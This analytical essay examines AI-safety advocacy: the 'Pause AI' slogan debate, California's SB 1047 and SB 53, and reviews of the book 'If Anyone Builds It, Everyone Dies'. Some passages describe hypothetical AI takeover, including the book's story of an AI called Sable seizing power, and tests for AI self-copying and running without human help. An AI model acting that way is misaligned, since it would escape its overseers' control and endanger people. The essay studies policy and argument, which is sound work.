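The AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu argued more broadly on the Effective Altruism Forum that effective altruists should be more critical of the advocates among them and expect more considered arguments. He wrote that short slogans and emojis in profile names, both common in "Pause AI" advocacy, were "inadequate for the level of nuance required" and could damage the credibility of people in the movement with onlookers.

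A commenter who ran an advocacy group agreed that more criticism would be useful, but called advocacy "inherently information-lossy" because advocates have to adapt an argument from one setting to persuade people in another, and both the public and decision-makers have less attention to give than experts do. The commenter said nuance is also lost inside movements, as leaders pass their views to organisers, who pass them to newcomers, who can end up with a rigid dogma.

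The same commenter compared two American campaigns that effective altruists had supported. Groups working on monetary policy put technical understanding first and changed their recommendations as the economy changed. The movement for criminal justice reform relied more on shared identity and mostly failed to adjust when conditions changed. The comparison rests on one person's impressions, but it suggests a more serious problem with slogans than the one Besiroglu named. Experts may forgive a placard for being short, but a movement that has recruited thousands of people around two words may struggle to change its demand when the facts change.

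When someone asked for an example of thoughtful advocacy, Besiroglu offered campaigns that encourage people to give part of their income to effective charities, which often acknowledge how demanding this is. He also mentioned advocates for wild animals, who tend to stress uncertainty and ask for research. The person who had asked didn't see how the first example resembled a public campaign for a pause. That doubt is fair, because someone deciding whether to donate can read for an hour first and each donation counts on its own, while a pause needs many people to press a government at once. Another commenter defended emojis and similar badges, arguing that almost every social movement has used them, but wanted the movement's senior figures not to use them.

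Besiroglu also disliked the phrase "doom is the default", partly because nobody could tell whether "default" meant a probability of 90, 70 or 50 per cent. Two readers answered that he seemed to disagree with the claim more than with the wording. The same may also apply to objections to "Pause AI", since a person who thinks a pause would be a mistake will find the slogan inadequate however long it is.

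### What the long debate brought out

The forum's members did debate a pause in detail in September 2023, when Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a series of posts on whether to push for one. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023), all the participants considered AI dangerous but disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether anyone could bring one about, and whether it would help or do harm. They came closer to agreeing that a successful pause would require governments to ban frontier models, such as any trained with more computing power than GPT-4, a position that "Pause Frontier AI" would have summarized fairly.

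The blogger Scott Alexander sorted the proposals in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. In one kind of pause, which needs no government involvement, a leading company stops when its systems are close to dangerous and uses its lead over competitors to do safety research. The researcher David Manheim instead proposed a regulatory pause, in which an agency like the FDA would readily approve small systems and closely monitor new frontier models. In the comments on another post, Manheim said he wanted a pause to begin in about two years and last until a treaty was in place. He wanted work on the treaty to start at once because climate treaties can take a decade to negotiate. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI broadly agreed that a multilateral agreement was needed, although another participant noted that Bensinger would ideally prefer a full stop.

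The machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose expected a pause to do harm. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023), she argued that alignment research is hard to separate from work on making models more capable, because many promising safety methods depend on capable models. Halting one might therefore halt the other. She described alignment research as "pretty bad" during an earlier period that she likened to a pause. She also thought that any realistic pause would favour the least responsible developers, who would ignore it, and that progress might jump dangerously when it ended.

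The jump could happen through what participants called an overhang. Governments might limit the computing power that companies may use in training while researchers keep finding more efficient training methods. When the limit is lifted, or someone breaks it, the next large training run would use all those improvements at once, which could produce a far more capable system than anyone has had time to prepare for.

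In a reply under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, one participant called this a straw man and quoted other contributors to show that they were not recommending a temporary pause for its own sake. One of them was not advocating a pause at that point, and thought a pause would be useful only if governments used it to build institutions that reduced the risk afterwards. Belrose and the people she was answering were partly arguing about different policies with the same name, even though each had thousands of words to explain which policy they meant.

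An anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory preferred a conditional pause. Companies would keep developing AI until a model reached a set level on tests of dangerous abilities, such as copying itself to other computers and running without human help. The threshold could be, for example, completing 80 per cent of the necessary steps with 80 per cent reliability. The company would then have to stop until it could show that the danger would not arise. The researcher argued that safety researchers would have more powerful models to study during such a pause, that clearer evidence of danger would strengthen the political will to maintain it, and that it would be easier to agree on because nobody would have to give up work already under way. Manheim doubted that anyone could write a clear criterion for too much risk, so he wanted a ban on very large models until a regulator existed to judge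 them. The researcher answered that "more powerful than GPT-4" was itself such a criterion.

This researcher worried mainly about the effects of campaigning. If the public demanded a pause, companies would do the safety work that looked best to the public, rather than the most valuable alignment research, which is technical and hard to explain. Politicians would also be tempted to choose measures that looked good, as they had been when they banned plastic straws. The issue might also become too controversial for governments to act on. The researcher thought the effect on companies was enough to make public pressure for a pause a mistake, but accepted that any campaign would have to call for some kind of pause. The researcher listed being easy to explain as a big advantage of an unconditional pause, because campaigners can get only about five words across.

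Elmore made the opposite case. She thought people worried about AI had concentrated on working inside companies and governments and had neglected outside pressure, while polls showed that most Americans favoured a pause. She expected legislators to rewrite any detailed proposal, so she thought campaigners should show public support for a law's aim and leave its text to others. She argued that each added condition would give someone another thing to corrupt, and that even people who misunderstood the demand for a pause would still be asking for something slower. She acknowledged the overhang problem and suggested that regulators could allow scheduled, limited increases in computing power. Her post received 263 points, the most of any listed in the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, while Belrose's drew the most comments, 167.

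### What better wording could have fixed

Adding a word or two to the slogan would have answered some of these objections. "Pause frontier AI worldwide" makes clear that narrow systems may continue and that nobody is asking one country to stop alone. PauseAI could have adopted it without changing its policy.

Better wording would not have satisfied Belrose. Whether a pause rewards cheats depends on how inspectors verify it. A pause could also end in a sudden jump, depending on whether the rules cover chips and research into training methods and how quickly the limits rise afterwards. Elmore's schedule of increases is a reasonable answer to the overhang, but it is a policy that would not fit on a placard, and neither would the conditions for starting and ending a pause.

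The conditional pause has a natural slogan, "If it's dangerous, don't build it", which is short and clear. Its anonymous defender observed that most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous AI system. But every AI company could endorse the slogan too, because the real disagreement is about which systems are dangerous and who decides. "Pause AI" is cruder, but a company still training larger models can't claim to comply with it.

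A third group of objections applied largely regardless of wording or policy detail. Companies would be under pressure to look good whether the public demanded a vague pause or a precise one. By the end of the dialogue, Miles was convinced that pausing was better than not pausing, but he still didn't know whether the world would be better off if people advocated it. He said the conversation had made him want somebody to advocate a pause, but hadn't made him want to do it himself.

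Elmore had predicted that people would find it hard to misread "Pause AI" in a harmful way. A bill introduced in 2026 by Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez complicates that prediction. It would impose a moratorium on building data centres, which Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, treats as one version of a pause and calls "bad policy and worse politics". Data centres run ordinary AI services as well as frontier training, so the moratorium is closer to the broad reading of the slogan that Miles had feared. The slogan may not be to blame, since many people oppose data centres for reasons such as electricity bills, but supporters couldn't learn from the slogan alone that this is the wrong kind of pause.

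### Later complaints about the demand and the tone

Forum members went on criticising PauseAI after 2023. One argued that most regulation slows AI anyway and also brings benefits that a pause alone does not, such as mandatory testing or better security. A supporter replied that such rules achieve little unless crossing a danger line triggers a pause. The critic also complained that protesters called the heads of AI companies evil, which he thought juvenile and lacking in nuance. Another reader pointed out that the protesters in the video he had offered as evidence chanted instead that the companies "suck" and that two executives were "reckless". The critic conceded that he might have misremembered but said he was "directionally correct", much the same defence that campaigners give for their slogans.

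By mid-2026 PauseAI's leaders were openly defending a simple demand as a tool. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes called a pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and said they would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. They argued that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand" and cannot be built around a hedged set of policy options. They leave most policy drafting to groups such as ControlAI and MIRI. The ways they list that the movement could fail include being seen as opposed to technology in general and being seen as Western and unilateral. They try to prevent the latter by asking only for a binding international treaty.

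Readers of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* doubted that PauseAI could control what its supporters wanted. One passed on a worry from a group chat that more skilful political operators would take over any large body of public support for stopping AI. For example, AI companies might set up an industry body that forbids everyone else's research and exempts their own as safety work. PauseAI's side replied that careful policy drafting by allied groups would make the demand harder to tamper with. This concedes much to the critics of 2023, because it means the slogan is protected from misuse only if other groups have written a detailed policy. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints about AI. The chapter's volunteers therefore try to bring conversations with politicians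 and journalists back to extinction.

Commenters also returned to tone. PauseAI and Elmore's PauseAI US are separate organisations, but one commenter thought the public would never tell them apart, so each would gain or suffer from what the other did. Another accused Elmore of making unwarranted personal attacks on Twitter and criticised PauseAI for not opposing them. A third had just read through her posts and found much of what she wrote appealing.

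### What PauseAI believes and what it leads with

PauseAI has since written down the distinction that Elmore drew in conversation. Its *Core Positions* contains ten claims that every chapter must adopt, "stripped of technical detail by design", and a longer analytical document supports them. A separate playbook explains how spokespeople can present some of the ten to anyone "from a journalist to a neighbour". PauseAI describes the positions as what its members stand on and the playbook as "what we lead with".

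The advice is for spokespeople to begin with things people have already seen, such as AI writing emails or replacing customer service staff, rather than with science fiction. They should then explain that companies are building far more powerful systems, and cite the AI companies' own predictions when they say that time is short. This addresses Miles's worry about weak arguments. The speaker uses a familiar harm to get attention but moves on quickly to the larger danger, so the case for a pause doesn't depend on the familiar harm.

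None of PauseAI's ten core positions is a demand for a pause. The last comes closest. In it, PauseAI asks that society, from ordinary people to international organisations, reach an "explicit, informed decision" about where AI should go. This aim is more cautious than the organisation's name suggests, and Miles could probably have endorsed it in 2023.

The two documents also word the forecast differently. *Core Positions* calls AGI or superintelligence "likely within a decade" and attributes this view to "many leading experts". The playbook says "most AI experts" believe that superintelligence "could" arrive within ten years, which is a weaker prediction but a stronger claim about how many experts share it. Elmore defended short messages on the grounds that they lose specificity but stay correct. However, "most" is just as specific as "many", and a spokesperson who uses it needs a survey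 to back it up.

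## California's SB 1047 and the attempt to answer critics clause by clause

Holly Elmore had advised pause campaigners to rally support for a law's aim and leave its text to others, but in California in 2024, supporters of AI regulation had a specific bill to defend. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 that February. Its three sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 22-word statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Wiener spent much of the year answering critics in writing, often point by point, and amending the bill.

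### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered expensive fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Outside auditors would check compliance every year, and the state's Attorney General could sue.

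SB 1047 would not have paused AI development, because it let companies train models of any size, including ones far above the limit in PauseAI's treaty proposal. They would not even have needed a licence, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) stressed.

The committee quoted the pause letter and the 22-word statement as reasons to regulate, so both reached legislators. It also described the bill as oversight in the face of possible human extinction. Wiener made a milder case for the bill. Its opening findings mention weapons and cyberattacks but not extinction, and he called it a "light touch, commonsense measure" in his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

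### Three disputed claims

The best-documented exchange was with the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Wiener (2024) responded to their objections one at a time in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill then required companies to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms a model might reasonably cause and how likely their safety protocol was to fail. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, and that "good faith mistakes are not perjury". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) supports him on this.

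A month later Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent a 14-page legal reply. The firm accepted that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct but made a better argument, that company officers would have to swear to judgements about risks nobody can measure precisely. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, it said, which would make the certificates less informative. On 15 August Wiener removed the perjury penalty, leaving only the existing law on giving false documents to public agencies. Writing for one of the sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin said the bill now created no new criminal liability.

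Y Combinator's sentence was wrong, but a sentence that short could have been accurate. a16z had introduced a podcast interview by saying, just as briefly, that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new regulator "could land a developer in jail for perjury". If "misrepresenting" means lying, that was a fair summary of the bill at the time.

The second claim was that the bill could act as "a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Developers of open-source models publish them for anyone to download and modify, and can't switch off copies running on other people's computers. Critics therefore objected to the shutdown requirement, which they called a kill switch. Wiener answered that it applied only to models the developer controlled, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear".

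The June text of SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping "a covered model" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the condition about control applied only to the derivatives. Brookings found the text ambiguous. Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, which suggested that published copies were exempt, but the first phrase suggested that they weren't. Wiener resolved the ambiguity by adding "controlled by a developer" to the first phrase as well.

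Part of the open-source objection still applied after this correction. The final bill required reasonable care before release, and Brookings noted that people can strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might decide that publishing a sufficiently dangerous model was careless. Anyone who thought developers should be free to publish such models had good reason to oppose the bill, however well Wiener drafted it.

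The third claim was that the bill would burden small companies. Wiener replied that it covered only models costing over $100 million to train, so startups were exempt. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the threshold for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 operations, had no minimum cost. The firm was right, but it also ignored the bill's definition of a developer when it claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would fall under the law. In August Wiener added a minimum cost of $10 million. Few small companies could have been close to the old threshold, because if 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, 3 × 10^25 would cost about $30 million. The minimum would have mattered more as computing became cheaper.

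The two sides also used "startup" differently. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in young companies that had each raised well over $100 million, and a company like that can be a startup without being small.

### What the answers cost

The long exchange improved parts of the bill. One clause would have let developers claim an exemption by showing that a model was safe, but they had to show this before training it, when there was nothing yet to test. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the clause, and in June the Assembly committee accepted the complaint and removed it.

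Inaccurate objections may have produced changes too. The bill required "reasonable assurance" from developers and stated that this did not mean certainty, but some critics said developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use of a model. Brookings thinks this misreading probably helped persuade Wiener to replace the phrase with "reasonable care", a more familiar but probably less demanding legal standard. In an open letter that May, Wiener (2024) had written that if people read only one thing in it, it should be that he was eager to work with them on improving the bill. The offer was generous, but opponents could also learn from it that objecting gets results.

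The concession that weakened the bill most was made to critics who had read it correctly. Under earlier versions, the Attorney General could sue a company for negligent safety practices before anything went wrong. After 15 August, the state could impose penalties only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic had asked for this change, which Brookings considered the most significant amendment and a serious loss of protection. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to The American Prospect. Andreessen Horowitz kept campaigning against the bill.

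Wiener simplified the bill when he called it "light touch", but the amendments changed what its supporters were asking for. Supporters who negotiate over a detailed text can end up with a weaker law even if they never understated their case in public.

### Three descriptions of one bill

Most Californians probably never read any of these letters. Pollsters had to describe the bill in a few sentences, and their results differed widely.

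In its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, described a law requiring companies to "conduct safety tests" and making them liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. The question also gave arguments from both sides, including the opponents' charge of "fear mongering". The Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, hired the polling firm Bold Decision. The firm's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) told respondents that "small startup companies" might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not following "orders from state bureaucrats". The question also warned that companies might leave California, and it gave no argument for the bill. Just before it, respondents had read that AI could bring the state up to 11 million jobs.

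In September AIPI wrote a third version with Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047 and later opposed the 2025 superintelligence statement. The question in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* listed safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General. It gave the opponents' argument that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, then the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

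| Poll (2024) | Respondents | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 9 July | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt for the Chamber of Commerce, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | 62% | 25% |

The Chamber told The American Prospect that its poll question came directly from the bill's language, and some of it did. The August version would have created a new regulator, although Wiener dropped that provision three days after the polling ended. Penalties could reach 10 per cent of a model's development cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, so a company with a $100 million model could owe $10 million and then $30 million. But a company that can spend $100 million training one model is hardly a small startup. Wiener said the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring".

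The poll with Ball is the most useful of the three because an opponent of the bill helped choose the words. Support was no lower than in AIPI's own July poll. This suggests that the Chamber got its result from how it described the bill and from leaving out the supporters' case, and that hearing a counterargument does not by itself turn most people against a bill. The comparison is rough because the polls differed in their dates, samples and earlier questions, and nobody assigned the wordings at random. Nobody ran an experiment on whether rebuttals like Wiener's persuade people, either.

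Support was also less firm than it looked from the headline figures. In AIPI's July poll, 47 per cent wanted their representatives to vote for the bill and 38 per cent were unsure. On a separate question, 47 per cent said a legislator's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote. In the September poll, the supporters' lead shrank to 26 points (54 per cent to 28) when respondents weighed a fuller set of arguments, and to 15 points (48 to 33) when they also learned which public figures were on each side.

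The public and the negotiators disagreed on at least one point. In early August, AIPI's *Poll* found that 69 per cent of California voters wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm, while 17 per cent preferred liability only after a catastrophe. Ten days later, Wiener largely gave up enforcement before harm. A 52-point gap is unlikely to be due to wording alone, though AIPI chose the questions and had an interest in the answer.

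### The veto

The Legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, by 29 votes to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) did not mention jail or a ban on open-source AI. His main objection was that the bill selected models by how much money and computation it took to train them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a system and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

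Newsom's objection that the bill did not cover small models was almost the reverse of the complaint Wiener had spent the summer answering. Investors had said the bill would catch small companies, and Wiener had added the $100 million threshold to reassure them. Y Combinator had also raised a version of Newsom's point, writing that a count of operations might not capture a future model's risks. Wiener had called that concern understandable and replied that regulators could adjust the computing threshold from 2027.

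Newsom's point about small models has some force, because the Assembly committee had itself said that a model with a tenth of the computation might one day be dangerous. But it is a reason to extend the law or to let regulators update it, and the bill already let them do so. Zvi, who supported the bill, argued against regulating uses instead. He said that if companies develop a dangerous system without precautions, rules about its use cannot be enforced against users, "let alone" the system itself.

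Lobbying and opposition from other Democrats may have influenced Newsom's veto beyond the reasons he published, but nobody outside his office can say how much. The American Prospect reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired a lobbyist close to Newsom, that Y Combinator had hired another, and that eight Democratic members of Congress from California had urged a veto. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill.

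### SB 53 in 2025

Senator Scott Wiener returned the next year with a narrower bill, SB 53. It required the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. His office presented it as carrying out the recommendations of a group of leading AI experts that Newsom had convened. The Legislature passed the bill in September 2025, and Newsom signed it.

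SB 53 was easier to explain, because people could understand "publish your safety plan" without hearing about perjury or derivatives. It also had the authority of the governor's own advisers behind it. Both made the bill easier to argue for, but Wiener was also asking for much less. The introduction to the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* called SB 53 "less severe" and said it focused on reporting, whereas SB 1047 had imposed liability. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz still objected, mostly to states regulating AI at all.

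The same introduction suggests that Wiener's earlier corrections had not spread widely. It gives SB 53's focus on the largest companies "rather than startups" as one reason the bill might be more popular, although Wiener had always said that SB 1047 had the same focus. It also describes SB 1047 as making companies liable for "any harms" their models caused, when the bill was about catastrophic harms.

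Newsom's published objection to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models, applied equally to SB 53, which he signed. SB 53's smaller demands and its origin in his own working group are more likely to explain why than any improvement in how Wiener argued.

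## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: a short book with a long online supplement

Scott Wiener answered his critics partly by rewriting his bill. MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI, had decided in 2024 to keep its demand fixed and answer objections separately. It would put the basic case in a short book and the complications in an online reference, while continuing to test its arguments against technical critics. The book came out in September 2025, and much of the dispute about it since then has been about what it leaves out.

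### Why MIRI refused to soften its message

Several people had told MIRI's communications manager that the group should be less bold, stay inside the Overton window and save up credibility instead of spending it "on being weird". MIRI rejected this advice for three reasons. Other organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach, so hardly anyone was speaking candidly. Audiences were numb to ordinary politics and could tell when someone was manipulating them. And the measures MIRI wanted were so large that only "the full unvarnished message" would persuade anyone to take them.

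The first reason supports a division of labour more than bluntness itself, since it would no longer apply if everyone else became blunt too. The second is a guess about audiences, for which MIRI offered no evidence. MIRI thought the third was probably the most important. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), Kelsey Piper reports a version of it from MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, with whom she has argued for years. Some campaigners warn that AI might end life on Earth and then ask companies to accept voluntary audits. Yudkowsky thinks they would be more popular if they asked for a ban, which at least fits the warning. Piper says she has no idea who is right about public opinion.

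MIRI accepted that people might ignore it or stop inviting it for a while, and counted on keeping a reputation for straight talk. That reputation raises the standard for its wording, so MIRI can't easily dismiss sympathetic experts who complain that the title of its book leaves out a condition.

### From a parable to a web page

Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares described it as concise, at about 60,000 words, and aimed at a broad audience. In the first part they explain why superintelligence would be dangerous, in the second they tell a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world, and in the third they call for an international ban. Each chapter opens with a parable and ends with a QR code that links to further arguments on a website.

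Chapter five, on whether a superintelligence with goals of its own would keep people around, shows how the layers fit together. Its parable is about birds and the stones in their nests. The authors then argue that an AI with strange purposes would no more happen to fill the future with flourishing people than humans happen to keep a prime number of stones in their homes. "In a sense, that's all there is to it," they write, but because many people resist the conclusion, they also answer several objections. One is that the AI might keep humans as pets. As Raemon, a LessWrong user, paraphrases the reply in *The title is reasonable* (2025), people keep dogs rather than wolves, and anyone hoping to be a pet should imagine what the equivalent changes would do to humans.

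A reader who still has doubts can follow the code to entries such as *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* The authors answer that the horse population fell by more than 80 per cent from its peak around 1910, and that the remaining horses survived because they were still useful or because somebody loved them. They argue that humans couldn't stay useful to a superintelligence, because it would find better uses for their matter and energy, so human survival would depend on whether it cared about them. The authors think it is unlikely to care even a little if companies race to build it.

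The horse example is more useful than the bird example because the entry makes clear what someone would have to believe to reject the conclusion. But even reviewers can miss an argument that the authors have moved to a website, or find it too thin. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Book Review*, complained that the authors had no compelling explanation for why humans keep monkeys around. A commenter replied with a link to the horse entry and added that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species. Piper usually found the missing steps when she looked for them in the online notes, but she pointed out that even fewer people would check the notes than would read the whole book.

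The online supplement does not replace the book. *Resources for Chapter 6* lists questions it skips because the book covers them, including how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone. *The Problem*, by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), is a better choice for people who want the whole case in one free document, and it takes about half an hour to read. In it, MIRI staff say that the "expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction. That claim is more careful than the book's title and not much harder to understand.

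The book appeared on the *New York Times* bestseller list of 5 October 2025, according to a copy of its Wikipedia article. Supporters had worked to get it there. *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained that early orders help a book onto the lists, that American orders count most, and that bulk orders of more than about 50 can count against it. The ranking therefore reflects organised support as well as public interest, and it doesn't measure how many people read the book. The book also reached some of the policymakers MIRI was after. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026.

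### A title without its condition

The title is six words long, and the book's full claim is 36. Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. They add that they are "not exaggerating for effect". The title omits the condition about techniques and understanding, which suggests that superintelligence will always be lethal. MIRI doesn't believe that, since it wants people to build one eventually.

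Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, made the best-known objection to this in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), whose title abbreviates the book's. He thought the first two parts were the best available explanation of the danger for general readers, and he recommended the book while rejecting its thesis. He was "quite sympathetic" to something like the longer claim. What bothered him was that the authors move back and forth between the longer claim and the unlimited title. He reconstructed the argument they would need to get from one to the other:

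1. If anyone built superintelligence with current techniques, in a world like today's, everyone would die.
2. However, the world may be very different by then. Superintelligence could be decades away, fairly powerful AI might have been around for years, and researchers might have much more experience in getting AI to do what they want.
3. Those differences will not change the outcome.
4. Therefore everyone will die.

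Shlegeris wrote that the authors are confident of the third step but say almost nothing in the book about it, or about the complication that makes it necessary. They wouldn't need it if they claimed that superintelligence will arrive before the world changes much, but they don't claim to know when it will arrive. He thinks the third step is false. He expects developers to see their systems take unintended, noticeably harmful actions well before superintelligence, and he sees many opportunities to reduce the risk along the way. This is also why he prefers incremental measures to a ban.

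The authors' online entry *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* says the book's title isn't meant to convey "complete certitude". It compares the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him. Nobody would correct the person shouting, so this is a fair defence of leaving out "probably", but it doesn't justify leaving out "with current techniques". The comparison also assumes that the vial contains poison, whereas Shlegeris doubts that AI built some years from now, by people who know more, would be as deadly.

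Raemon denied that the title was an exaggeration, because the authors have written for years that they believe it. He also denied that they had reached this belief through obvious mistakes. He had more sympathy for people who regretted that the most visible views are the simplest and most extreme. He argued that the "it" in the title means an AI that is smart enough to defeat humanity and that engineers have grown through opaque training rather than designed. If researchers first come to understand such systems much better, they will be building something else, which the authors' claim does not cover. He conceded that the authors are "slightly unclear" about what counts as current techniques.

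That lack of clarity matters more than Raemon allows. Suppose researchers spend five more years on safety with a lot of help from AI. If the result counts as a new understanding, the longer claim does not apply to it, and the authors need a separate argument for stopping now. If it doesn't count, the authors need the third step. Raemon treats "Shut It Down" as a secondary thesis that someone can reject while accepting the first, but the title makes the two hard to tell apart.

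One commenter on Shlegeris's review sketched an argument for stopping AI that doesn't require certainty about extinction. It would acknowledge that weaker AI systems will probably transform the world before superintelligence arrives, in ways that could help or harm, and that this makes extinction less certain. It would then call relying on such an unpredictable mess to save everyone "a dumb plan". A paragraph making this argument would have added little to the length of a 60,000-word book. Another commenter liked the idea but not the lower confidence, because economic pressure in the years before superintelligence might make AI harder to stop. Shlegeris said he would support demanding an extremely low probability of extinction from AI developers.

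Adding a condition to the title would have been a worse choice. One commenter defended the gamble by guessing that another carefully hedged warning had a 95 per cent chance of changing little. The number is invented, but books with calmer titles had already been tried. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) lists four earlier books on the dangers of advanced AI, among them Darren McKee's *Uncontrollable*. Shlegeris told McKee that he had seen copies around but had not read it, and if a specialist can overlook such a book, general readers can too.

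But the blunt title puts some people off. Jeremy Williams, an environmental writer who had spent the year reading about AI, called it "hyperbolic" in *Book review* (2026) and said the book had not been on his list. Linß (2026), in *Maschine gegen Mensch*, a review for a German news agency, found the authors' fears plausible but reported that they are certain of a hostile takeover. This is only a slight distortion, since according to Kraus, Yudkowsky had told a *New York Times* columnist that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI.

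Shlegeris later commented that the mistaken thesis was a bigger problem than he had thought, because people like him have to recommend the book with a warning that it is "overblown" and skips important steps.

### The years before superintelligence

In *More Was Possible* (2025), published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier thought the authors had damaged their argument by making it accessible. Collier judged the book easier to read than their earlier writing but "significantly less coherent".

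Her main example was fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it. In MIRI's older writing, this helped explain why people would have only one chance to align a superintelligence, since the systems they could practise on would be nothing like it. Yudkowsky and Soares still say that humanity gets one shot, but she found only two sentences about fast takeoff, both in the introduction. She argued that people will have more than one try if progress is gradual.

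She also objected to how much the book emphasizes that engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them. The authors use this to explain why AI will have alien values. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AI by hand, so Collier doubted that the growing of AI was his real reason. She advised newcomers to read his old blog posts, which are long but contain "the real argument".

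Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the argument doesn't need a fast takeoff. The book's story about Sable deliberately features an AI that can't improve itself much until it has taken power from humans. He compared the single chance to deflecting an asteroid detected late. Engineers can learn a lot from earlier space missions, but they still get only one attempt, because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible.

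Harms is right that practice, however long, still leaves a last attempt. But how much practice people get, and how well its lessons carry over, affects whether that attempt is hopeless or merely frightening. Harms agrees that a long, slow period with weaker systems would help, but he expects it to be insufficient. That is a claim about how hard alignment is, and the asteroid example doesn't settle it. So even if AI is dangerous at any speed, the speed of progress affects how confident anyone should be in the claim in the book's title.

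Other reviewers had trouble at the same point. Kraus consulted the online supplement, which compares testing alignment on weak AI to testing a Mars spacecraft only on Earth, and still could not tell why the authors expected such a clean break between AI that is safe to study and AI that is too powerful to stop. Piper thought the weakest part of the case was the claim that a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight. Shlegeris's third step covers the same years. These critics disagree about much else, so the authors probably cut too much of the argument here, and the supplement did not make up for it.

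### A reader from outside the field

Most of these reviewers already knew the debate and weren't the people the authors most wanted to reach. The anonymous writer of *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* was closer to that audience. The reviewer had a background in social science and national security and had not thought much about AI risk. (MIRI particularly hoped to reach policy advisers with national security experience, among others.) Before reading the book, the reviewer considered extinction by AI far-fetched and suspected that executives talked about it to advertise their products.

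Afterwards the reviewer was "really just not sure". The reviewer found Yudkowsky and Soares "much more convincing" because they seemed sincere and were proposing something that would hurt technology companies' profits. The reviewer also accepted that nobody knows where the threshold for superintelligence lies, so a company might cross it through recklessness. The reviewer's response to their apparent sincerity is slight evidence for MIRI's belief that audiences respond to people who aren't playing politics.

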